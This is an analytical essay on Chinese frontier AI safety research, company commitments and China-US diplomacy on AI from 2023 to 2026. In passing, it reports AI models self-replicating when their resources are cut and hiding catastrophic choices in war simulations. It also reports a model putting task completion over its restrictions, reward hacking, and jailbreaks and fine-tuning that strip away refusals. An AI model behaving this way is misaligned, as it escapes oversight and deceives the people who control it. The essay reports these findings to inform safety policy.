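In October 2023 Concordia AI listed 13 Chinese laboratories that had done notable safety research. It then built a database of papers and preprints (drafts posted online before peer review) from April 2023 to May 2024. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, Chinese researchers released an average of 6 papers a month on frontier AI safety in the first seven months and nearly 15 a month in the next six, or roughly 130 in all.

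Concordia AI counted a paper if Chinese authors had contributed substantially to it and it dealt with large models or AI models for scientific research. It excluded studies of smaller models, even those relevant to safety, and work on protecting models from theft. It included papers on watermarking and detecting deepfakes, which have little to do with weapons or with losing control of AI.

The rise from 6 papers to nearly 15 probably overstates the growth in concern. Chinese companies released many large models in 2023, so researchers had far more to study. If someone had spent years trying to fool small image classifiers and then tried the same methods on a chatbot, the new paper would have been added to the database even if its author was no more worried than before. The count still shows that more people in China were working on the safety of the most capable systems.

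The second survey listed only 11 research groups because Concordia AI had made its rule stricter. Each group now needed a researcher who was among the last two or three authors on at least three papers in the database. In this field, the last authors are usually the senior people who guided the work. Concordia AI dropped five groups from the old list, merged two at Tsinghua and added four. Eight of the 11 had a senior researcher who had won or come close to a best-paper award at a major conference, or who ranked in the top 2 per cent of their field by citations. So able researchers had taken up the subject, although they may have earned those honours for work unrelated to safety.

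It is also hard to say which research on the list is Chinese. The list includes a ByteDance team whose safety researchers were in the United States and the Asian laboratory of Microsoft, an American company.

### Chinese and American output compared

Concordia AI did not count Western papers by the same rule. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University has counted papers from both countries, but it defines AI safety much more broadly, including work on gender bias and algorithmic fairness. ETO trained a machine-learning model to find relevant articles in a very large academic database. Its results leave out articles published only in Chinese.

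ETO has published three counts of AI safety articles for overlapping periods. *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017 to 2022, *Still a drop in the bucket* covers 2018 to 2023, and *AI safety* covers 2019 to 2024. The table gives the share of articles with at least one author at an organisation in each country. "Highly cited" means the top tenth of each year's articles by citations.

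| Period | US share | Chinese share | US share, highly cited | Chinese share, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The United States was clearly ahead in 2023, but its apparent decline is doubtful. The shares work out to about 13,500 American articles for 2018–2023, but ETO's next edition reports 11,829 for 2019–2024. The total should have risen when the period moved forward a year, because ETO also found that American output grew by 66 per cent between 2019 and 2024. ETO probably changed its data or how it classified articles between editions.

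Chinese output grew by 365 per cent over the same years, from a much lower base. If both countries' output rose by a constant number of articles each year, China's annual total went from about a quarter of the American total in 2019 to about three-quarters in 2024. Tsinghua published more highly cited safety articles than any other organisation, with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Among companies, Tencent published 162 articles, Alibaba 125 and Meta 124.

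Chinese researchers at first showed little interest in AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that 5 per cent of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 dealt with safety, compared with 1 per cent of Chinese ones.

These figures are poor evidence of how much research either country did on extreme risks. ETO found 6,772 Chinese safety articles in six years, an average of more than 1,100 a year, while Concordia AI found roughly 130 in 13 months, so most of the articles ETO counted must be about something other than frontier models. A fair comparison of the two countries would apply Concordia AI's rule to American papers, which neither organisation has done.

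### What Chinese researchers studied

In 2023 Chinese researchers were strongest in robustness and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A robust model keeps behaving properly when someone gives it misleading or hostile input. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind those people prefer. Western companies also used RLHF, and not only to make models safer.

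Zhu Jun, a Tsinghua professor and co-founder of RealAI, led a team that tested the robustness of chatbots by altering images slightly so that the chatbots would misread them. The team developed the images using models whose inner workings it could inspect, then tried them on commercial chatbots. According to Concordia AI, the attack worked 22 per cent of the time on Google's Bard, 26 per cent on Microsoft's Bing Chat, 45 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-4V and 86 per cent on Baidu's ERNIE Bot.

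Researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara, trained several Chinese and Western models that anyone can download on 100 harmful examples, which took one hour on a single graphics processor. The models then produced harmful content but remained useful for ordinary tasks. This matters for frontier risk because a developer who releases a model openly can't rely on its refusals to last.

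Chinese and Western work differed most in dangerous-capability evaluations. Concordia AI found in its first survey that Chinese developers mostly tested whether their models gave truthful answers and avoided toxic content. OpenAI had already used experts to test whether GPT-4 would help with biological misuse. A model that passes every test of toxic content can still help a capable chemist do harm, so Chinese tests in 2023 could not have detected several of the dangers that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin described in the joint texts.

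University researchers began to fill this gap within months. By May 2024, Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a benchmark, or standard test, with more than 200 questions on subjects such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation, and Tianjin University had published one that tested for power-seeking and "self-awareness". Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was much rarer in Concordia AI's database, partly because researchers often do it on models too small for the database to count.

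### The alignment surveys of autumn 2023

Three Chinese groups published long reviews of the field in September and October 2023. These reviews are useful evidence because they show which problems each group considered part of the field.

A group led from Peking University published *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* on 30 October. Its authors included Gao Wen and Zhu Songchun, who would soon raise the dangers of AGI with Party and political audiences. The survey separates "forward" alignment, which covers training, from "backward" alignment, which covers checking the trained system and governing its use. Forward alignment includes keeping a system aligned in situations unlike those it was trained on, a problem that Bengio and colleagues also raised.

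Xiong Deyi's group at Tianjin University published one review of alignment and another of evaluations. The group distinguished outer alignment (whether the goal developers set is the one they really want) from inner alignment (whether the model actually adopts that goal). It also covered tests for power-seeking and scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that outperform them at a task.

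Researchers at Fudan University reviewed work on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. They warned that people might be unable to "reliably control" such agents, and that agents more intelligent than humans could "attempt to seize control of the world" if they developed ambitions. They wanted researchers to understand how powerful agents work before anyone built them.

The Tianjin categories and much of the vocabulary came from Western research, but the reviews show that Chinese researchers could explain the problem in technical detail, which is better evidence of understanding than signing a statement. Concordia AI publicised the Peking review and three of its staff members helped write it, so the review is not independent of Concordia AI.

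### What companies did

Chinese companies did much less about frontier risks. Many had published ethics principles since 2018, but these were general and did not deal with frontier models. Concordia AI's first survey described the companies' approach to frontier risks as largely passive. By then, several leading American companies had made commitments on watermarking, paying outsiders to find flaws, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Some had also formed an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

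Chinese developers disclosed a little more over the next six months, though not about frontier risks. Zhipu AI explained how it used human feedback, but treated safety as avoiding harmful, toxic or controversial content. DeepSeek described alignment with human values as its ultimate aim, but reported no results on any safety benchmark. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed nonprofit, claimed to have reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way its designers did not intend. It did not explain how it measured the improvement.

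A senior vice president of Ant Group, a financial technology company, said in December 2023 that nearly 20 per cent of the technical staff working on its large models dealt with ethics. That would have almost exactly met Kai-Fu Lee's proposal, but nobody outside the company could check the figure, and "ethics" may have included a lot of content moderation.

The AI Industry Alliance of China, which has government backing, set up a safety committee in September 2023 and announced an alignment project in October. Its first benchmark mostly concerned content and data security. It also tested for AI "consciousness" by looking for signs that a model demanded rights or was hostile to humanity. Such a test could detect threatening statements, but it reveals little about whether a model could copy itself or help with a weapon.

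Public funding was also modest. China's main science foundation offered its first grants for aligning large models around this time. The programme was worth 3 million yuan (about $400,000), and two of its six topics concerned alignment or safety testing.

### The excuse of being behind

By spring 2024 the experts' warnings had done little to change how Chinese companies tested their models, even though the head of Zhipu had signed the Beijing red lines. In the companies' defence, Chinese models were less capable than the leading ones, and there is little point in testing whether a model can guide someone through making a pathogen if it struggles with ordinary laboratory chemistry.

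The defence is reasonable for 2023, but it has limits. Developers need practice at such tests before they have a dangerous model. Companies that release models openly have more reason than others to test early, since they cannot recall a model after release. If being behind was the real reason, Chinese companies should have started publishing such tests once they caught up.

Chinese companies caught up faster than many people expected. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) judged that by January 2025 they were "clearly producing models at AI's frontier", especially among open models.

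### Promises in Seoul and Beijing

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to identify the levels of risk they would not accept and to plan what they would do if a model reached those levels. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, although the organisers had approached others. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025, so two probably joined later.

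On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu, signed domestic commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), they promised to fund safety teams, carry out red teaming, protect data and infrastructure, allow some outside oversight, and research frontier safety, particularly for AI agents and robots.

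Some of the Chinese text is identical to the Seoul commitments, and Singer thinks it drew directly on them. But the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, which were central to the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that such thresholds may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. Without them, a company can release a model even after tests give alarming results, and still keep its commitments.

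China Media Project's complaint that the pledge puts political security first is partly fair, since red teaming can test for forbidden opinions as well as for help with weapons. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which works closely with the alliance, seems to have wanted the pledge to cover more than political security. It asked the signatories to report on their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. In July 2025 the commitments gained a passage on assessing misuse "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

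### A Chinese framework for frontier risks

Also in July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which supplied the thresholds that the pledge lacked. For each type of danger, it sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. A developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add safeguards and oversight before continuing. If the model crosses a red line, the developer may have to halt its development or release. One red line for biology is a model making harmful agents easier to acquire and spread, and the framework names benchmarks for measuring how close a model is to that line.

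Anthropic and OpenAI use a similar structure, so this is good evidence that some Chinese and Western experts had come to recommend the same measure. However, it is only a model, and no company has to adopt it.

The laboratory also used the framework to test recent models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. In its 2025 tests no model crossed a red line, though some crossed yellow ones. A later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), tested remedies. One method reduced models' measured effect on people's opinions by up to 62 per cent. But telling AI agents to behave safely gave only superficial protection against the bad habits they picked up as they learned from experience.

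Other Chinese groups were also studying frontier risks. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 21 models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as when their computing resources were being cut. More than half showed some tendency to replicate without control (Concordia AI described the study in late 2025). Researchers from two institutes led by Andrew Yao ran 14,400 simulations in which models made decisions about war and other emergencies. Many models chose catastrophic actions without any malicious prompting and then tried to hide them. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), with Zeng Yi as senior author, presented a benchmark for frontier risks. Yao and Zeng had both warned about such dangers in 2023, and institutions they led now had staff working on them.

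CAICT took up these concerns more slowly. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it acknowledged in late 2025 that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely soon. It gave the danger much less weight than Yao and Zeng did. CAICT was more worried about cyberattacks, and found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse. In February 2026 it added frontier risks to its benchmark, as *AI Safety in China #26* reports.

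### Company practice in 2026

At least 12 companies worldwide had a frontier safety framework by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The three Chinese developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had published none by summer 2026. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments two years earlier. By 2026, the developers' lag behind the frontier was no longer much of an explanation for the missing frameworks.

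A panel that included Zeng Yi and Stuart Russell gave Z.ai and Alibaba a D-minus and DeepSeek an F. Anthropic got the best grade, which was only a C-plus. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, so poor safety practice was not limited to China. The index rewards publication, which is more customary among American companies than Chinese ones. But the reviewers mainly criticized the Chinese companies for leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance, which they called "complete passivity".

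The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. Only nine of the models had results published at or before launch. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* adds that none of the major developers had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks together. The percentage is less informative than it looks because it counts every release since 2021, including many models too weak to be dangerous, and SemiAnalysis gave no American figure for comparison.

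Chinese companies also test more than they publish. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results. In 2025, two industry experts, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, joined legal scholars in urging Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about the safety of frontier systems. But companies do not always control what they may disclose. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai kept a public list of software flaws its GLM-5.3 model had found, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases.

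Some companies changed their practice in 2026. Headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* suggest that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages and that Moonshot curbed its Kimi models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Moonshot had begun a review after researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons (Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*). ByteDance set up a department for AI data and safety, but the work listed in TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) is mostly collecting, generating and cleaning training data.

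Tests by outsiders show more clearly how the models behave. Concordia AI compared American and Chinese models on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the GPT and Claude models have consistently low risk scores, while the scores of DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell in areas that included cyberattacks. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, similarly found that DeepSeek's version 4.1 was much safer than its predecessors and close to the leading closed models in several areas, but that it sometimes put finishing a task ahead of its restrictions (Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*).

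Western companies have weakened some of the promises that had set them apart from Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. In some cases, they made a pause depend on what competitors did. This was the main reason the two groups' positions on pausing were closer in 2026 than in 2023, although Western companies still published far more about their tests.

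## What the two governments wrote and agreed

Experts can't order companies to test their models, as governments can, so their agreement would have had little practical effect if neither government took it up. Official texts need careful reading, because governments also sign statements for reasons unrelated to the hazards described in them, such as prestige or a wish to stop a rival from writing the rules.

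### Three texts in two weeks

China, the United States and Britain each produced an important text on AI between 18 October and 1 November 2023. Xi Jinping announced the first of these, the Global AI Governance Initiative, at the Belt and Road Forum, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The forum brings together countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, most of them developing. China's ambassador to the United Nations then sent the text to the Secretary-General with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

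In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and asked countries to work together against misuse by terrorists, extremists and organised criminals. Loss of control and misuse were the two dangers that most worried the scientists at Ditchley, but the ministry explained neither. Its sentence on human control is mostly about explainable models and accurate data, and the ministry wrote nothing about catastrophe or machines more capable than people. It also wanted countries to "align AI development with humanity's common values", but it meant values such as peace and justice, which have little to do with the technical problem of alignment.

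Much of the Initiative is about access to AI. The ministry wanted every country to have equal rights to develop and use it, whatever the country's size or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", phrases that Chinese officials often use about American alliances and export controls. It wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI, and supported United Nations discussions on a new international institution for this purpose. It also wanted AI technologies to be available under open-source terms, which is hard to reconcile with keeping them from terrorists.

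President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October. Much of its 36 pages in the Federal Register deals with everyday problems such as privacy, discrimination and jobs. The part on frontier AI is far more specific than the Chinese text. It covers large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, or evading human control through deception.

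The order also required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government, describe how it protected the model from theft, and hand over the results of red teaming. For models trained on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Probably no general-purpose model had reached 10²⁶ operations at the time, so that threshold concerned future models.

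Biden wanted the United States to lead internationally, and told his officials to develop technical standards with allies and partners and to promote American approaches to managing risk. The third text, the Bletchley Declaration, came from the British AI Safety Summit on 1 November. The table compares all three texts.

| | China's Initiative | US executive order | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
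| Loss of control | AI should always remain under human control | Models that evade human control through deception | Unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Misuse | Terrorists, extremists, organised crime | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation |
| Duties on developers | General principles | Reports on the largest models | Encouragement to be open about plans |
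| Where to make rules | United Nations | Allies, partners and standards bodies | Existing forums and further summits |
| Access to technology | Equal rights for all countries | American leadership | Help for developing countries |

The Chinese and American texts differ most in the last two rows, largely because the United States was ahead in the technology. It had good reason to set standards with friendly countries, while China, which was behind, had good reason to ask for open access and a forum where most members are developing countries. The two governments could hold these positions and still share the same opinion of the risks, but even officials who agreed about the dangers would disagree about where to discuss them.

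### The dispute over China's invitation

The British government invited China to Bletchley Park despite strong opposition within the governing Conservative Party. In late October Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and could not be trusted to honour anything it signed. Sunak argued that a serious strategy for AI had to at least try to involve every leading AI power. Evidence that Chinese scientists were worried would not have answered Truss's objection, which was about whether the Chinese government would keep its word.

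China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology. In his speech he repeated the Initiative's demand that all countries, large or small, have equal rights to develop and use AI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent also took part.

In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration, the same count the UK government (2023) gave when announcing it. Some accounts say 29 countries. The official text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 29 names under the heading of countries represented, but one of them is the EU. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries and the EU.

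### What China and the United States accepted at Bletchley

The declaration is the clearest evidence that both governments were willing to name frontier risks in public. They agreed that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. By signing, the Chinese government went further on biotechnology than most of its scientists had in public that year.

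China also got language it could use at home and among developing countries. The declaration refers to the digital divide, helping developing countries build their own AI, and rules that may differ with "national circumstances". It mentions the United Nations only in connection with the Sustainable Development Goals, so China did not get its preferred venue.

The declaration included none of the main demands that the scientists who signed the Ditchley statement had made a day earlier: compulsory registration, red lines and a third of research budgets for safety. The governments agreed on the hazard, but not on any measure that would have cost companies money. They encouraged developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about their plans, which a company could do by publishing almost anything.

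A smaller group met on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the resulting statement on safety testing, names the EU and ten countries, including the United States. It also lists ten companies, all Western. China is not named, and neither are Alibaba and Tencent, which had come to the summit, so China's exclusion may have been deliberate. But 18 of the 28 countries are missing, including India, Brazil and Switzerland. The governments that went on to discuss testing unreleased models were mostly American allies, largely in line with Biden's order.

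Scientists had some influence on the Bletchley summit, though it is easier to trace on the British side. Yoshua Bengio advised the British government's taskforce on frontier AI before the summit, and the government chose him to lead the scientific report it commissioned there. China later nominated Zeng Yi to that report's advisory panel. At least one of the Chinese scientists who had warned of extinction therefore gained an official international role through the summit, but his nomination does not show that he had persuaded anyone in Beijing.

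### One sentence in a Chinese standard

China's standard for generative AI is better evidence of what the state was prepared to require. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must file it with the authorities and submit a safety assessment, and the standard explains how to carry out that assessment. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the final version on 29 February 2024.

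To check content, company staff must examine at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, and at least 96 per cent must be free of all 31 listed risks. An automated check, using keywords and classification models, must cover at least 10 per cent of the data, and at least 98 per cent of that sample must pass. The company must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer at least 90 per cent acceptably. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of at least 300 questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of another 300 that it ought to answer, some of them about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics. Excluding the automated check, these tests require at least 5,600 individual checks.

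A single sentence in the general provisions covers frontier risks. Under it, companies should pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI, be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify", and focus on the danger that people will use AI to write malware or to create biological or chemical weapons. A company could meet this part of the standard simply by considering these risks, because the standard does not define self-replication or give any test questions or pass mark for it, and none of the 31 listed risks covers help with building a weapon.

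A comparison with the October 2023 draft suggests that the drafters knew the difference between an aim and a requirement. In TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), generated content "shall not contain erroneous content", which no language model could achieve. The final version only requires companies to use technical measures to reduce errors. At about the same time, the drafters added a concern about deception, self-replication and weapons, which companies didn't have to act on. The general provisions of the October draft mention none of these.

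Nobody has said publicly who proposed the addition, but its timing and wording make it plausible that scientists did. It came in the four months after the Ditchley and Bletchley meetings, and "self-replicate" is a researcher's term that a censor would be unlikely to choose. The organisations that drafted the final version include Tsinghua University, Fudan University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhipu AI, alongside police and cybersecurity institutes. The sentence covers four of the five dangers for which scientists drew red lines in Beijing, all but power seeking. But TC260 published it ten days before that meeting began, so it cannot have been copied from the Beijing statement.

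Siddiqui and colleagues note that a later draft dropped the sentence's reference to chemical and biological weapons. The committee may have decided that a standard for chatbot content was the wrong place for such a warning, or a lawyer may have objected to a requirement that nobody could check. The standard then went through the formal process for national standards. A draft of the national version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), came out in May 2024, and the final version, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025.

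Chinese officials remained interested in AI risks after the deletion. In September 2024 TC260 published a broader AI Safety Governance Framework to put Xi's Initiative into practice. It lists both AI that escapes human control and AI that spreads knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as risks. However, the framework is guidance and does not require companies to pass any test before releasing a model.

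In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the English version that Siddiqui and colleagues quote. The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", so the phrase could refer to protection against foreign interference or forbidden content. But the Committee put it in a passage on public safety that also covers disasters and biosafety, which suggests a concern with large-scale harm. It was unclear which kind of harm the Committee meant, and whether it wanted a new institution or more work from existing ones.

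### A comparison of 44 documents

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of what the two countries had written. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and by June they had sorted 430 quotations from them by type of risk and type of measure. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read the originals. Siddiqui and colleagues left out international declarations such as Bletchley's to focus on what each side told its own people, so their evidence is a useful check on the diplomatic texts.

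Two of the researchers then separately rated how far the countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences between their ratings by discussion. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material showed the same understanding on both sides, "moderate" if there was some agreement but with important differences, and "weak" if the two sides' understandings were mostly different.

| Overlap | Risks | Measures |
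|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; unexplainable models; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; registration or licensing; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on inputs; liability; trial schemes |

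The strongest agreement was on ordinary product safety. Any government would want reliable products, so this is weak evidence of shared concern about frontier AI. Siddiqui and colleagues rated agreement as moderate on dangerous capabilities, the most relevant category here, which covers weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy and self-replication.

Siddiqui and colleagues saw "quite strong overlap" on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but even that rating depends on thin Chinese evidence. For China, they cite the sentence in the standard, part of which the committee later removed, and a safety benchmark from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. CAICT tested whether models gave out information on hazardous chemicals, but classed this as illegal content, along with gambling and pornography. Biden's order instead addressed how much more an AI system would help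 someone build a weapon than the internet already does.

They found limited recognition of persuasion as a risk in China, though Chinese regulators have long worried about algorithms that can mobilise the public. They found some Chinese concern about self-replication and evasion of human control, but much more in the American documents.

Similar measures could also serve different purposes. Both countries had something like registration, but Biden's order applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, while Chinese companies had to register services that could influence public opinion. A very large model used only inside a laboratory would have fallen under only the American rule, and a small chatbot with a large audience under only the Chinese one. American companies had promised outside audits because independent testers find things that developers miss, while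 Alibaba presented them as an option for companies that could not do the work themselves.

The two sets of documents are poorly matched. Of the 189 American quotations, 161 came from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's order. Of the 241 Chinese quotations, 115 came from companies and only 82 from the state or the Party. The paper therefore partly compares the White House with Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies. Siddiqui and colleagues also took some of their Chinese government documents from Concordia AI's 2023 report, so their work is not a fully independent check on Concordia AI's account of China. Siddiqui and colleagues were looking for promising subjects for talks, and the paper discusses only the strong and moderate categories in detail.

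The American half of the comparison was out of date before the paper appeared, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a new order he signed in June 2026 contains some similar tasks but keeps government oversight of the most advanced models voluntary.

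### Biden, Xi and one meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after Bletchley. The White House said the talks would address the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese account listed the AI dialogue with several other new channels, on subjects such as drugs and military communication. Both governments wanted these channels to help stabilise a bad relationship. The risks made AI a suitable subject, but the talks also served this diplomatic purpose, which both governments would have had even if AI posed no such risks.

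There is little sign that scientists arranged this. One person known to have raised AI risks with Xi is Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state. Siddiqui and colleagues mention that he spoke to Xi in 2023 about the need for high-level cooperation on these risks. Kissinger had written about AI for several years, but Xi received him as an old friend of China who had helped build its relations with the United States.

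The two governments held their only meeting under this agreement in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side, and a diplomat responsible for North America led the Chinese side. The governments issued no joint statement. The Americans called the discussion candid and constructive and said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese called it in-depth, professional and constructive, but said they had objected firmly to American restrictions on their AI industry. They also repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI.

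In Geneva, both sides held almost the same positions as in October 2023. The Americans wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI, and the Chinese also wanted to discuss access to it. Neither side announced a second meeting.

The two governments had slightly more success at the United Nations that year. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, and the United States supported a Chinese one on helping developing countries build up their AI. Both resolutions were non-binding and contained few demands on companies developing frontier models. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China did not join the governments' statement.

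### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. This was the two governments' most concrete agreement on AI to that point. It was easy to understand, and it required little of either government because neither military was known to want AI to make that decision.

Sixteen months before the Lima understanding, Zeng Yi had asked the Security Council for human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the idea owes at least as much to nuclear policy as to scientists. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in 2022, and American officials had then pressed China and Russia to follow. The Lima understanding is best explained as a success for that effort. It deals with only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, in which people give a machine control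 of a weapon, and does not address a system that escapes from a laboratory.

The understanding included no way to verify compliance. Biden had two months left in office, and no regular AI talks followed for well over a year. The American tone changed at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". China signed the Paris declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

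In July 2025 the two governments again published rival plans within days of each other. The Trump administration wanted to win the AI race and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It had largely stopped using the word "safety", but it did want government experts to test frontier models for national security risks. China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. The disagreement about which international forum to use had not narrowed since 2023 and may have widened.

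### The incident channel of September 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting revived official talks on AI. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel could matter if, for example, an AI system in one country attacked computers in the other and officials had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate.

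The White House said the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is likely to confuse anyone who searches official texts for signs of concern. Scientists such as Zeng and Bengio use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people, but Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. An official dialogue on "super intelligence" could therefore be entirely about existing chatbots.

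The presidents wanted different things from the channel. According to Business Today's *Trump Xi meet*, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, while Trump stressed the American lead. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China. Trump's position would still allow the two governments to warn each other about incidents, but it would rule out most of what the scientists had asked for at Ditchley, including that developers stop if they could not show that a system was safe.

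The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who manages relations with China for Trump, negotiated it with Vice Premier He Lifeng, China's chief trade negotiator, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Their involvement gave the dialogue powerful sponsors but also tied it to the trade truce. If the truce broke down, the two men would have less reason to meet, however serious the risks from AI had become. No scientist is known to have taken part directly in the negotiations, though both men had presumably heard scientists' warnings by then.

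### Shenzhen and an unwritten agreement

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The English text of the 2023 Initiative uses the same words. Xi's consistency over three years is some evidence of concern, but by 2026 this was a stock phrase, and he still did not explain which systems he meant or how anyone would keep control of them.

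The Chinese government said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened its limits on Chinese use of advanced chips.

On American television the next day, Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. If so, the agreement went well beyond nuclear weapons. In the same interview he also described a narrower agreement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". If a machine chose every target and an officer then approved the attack, that would satisfy the narrower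 version but probably not the broader one.

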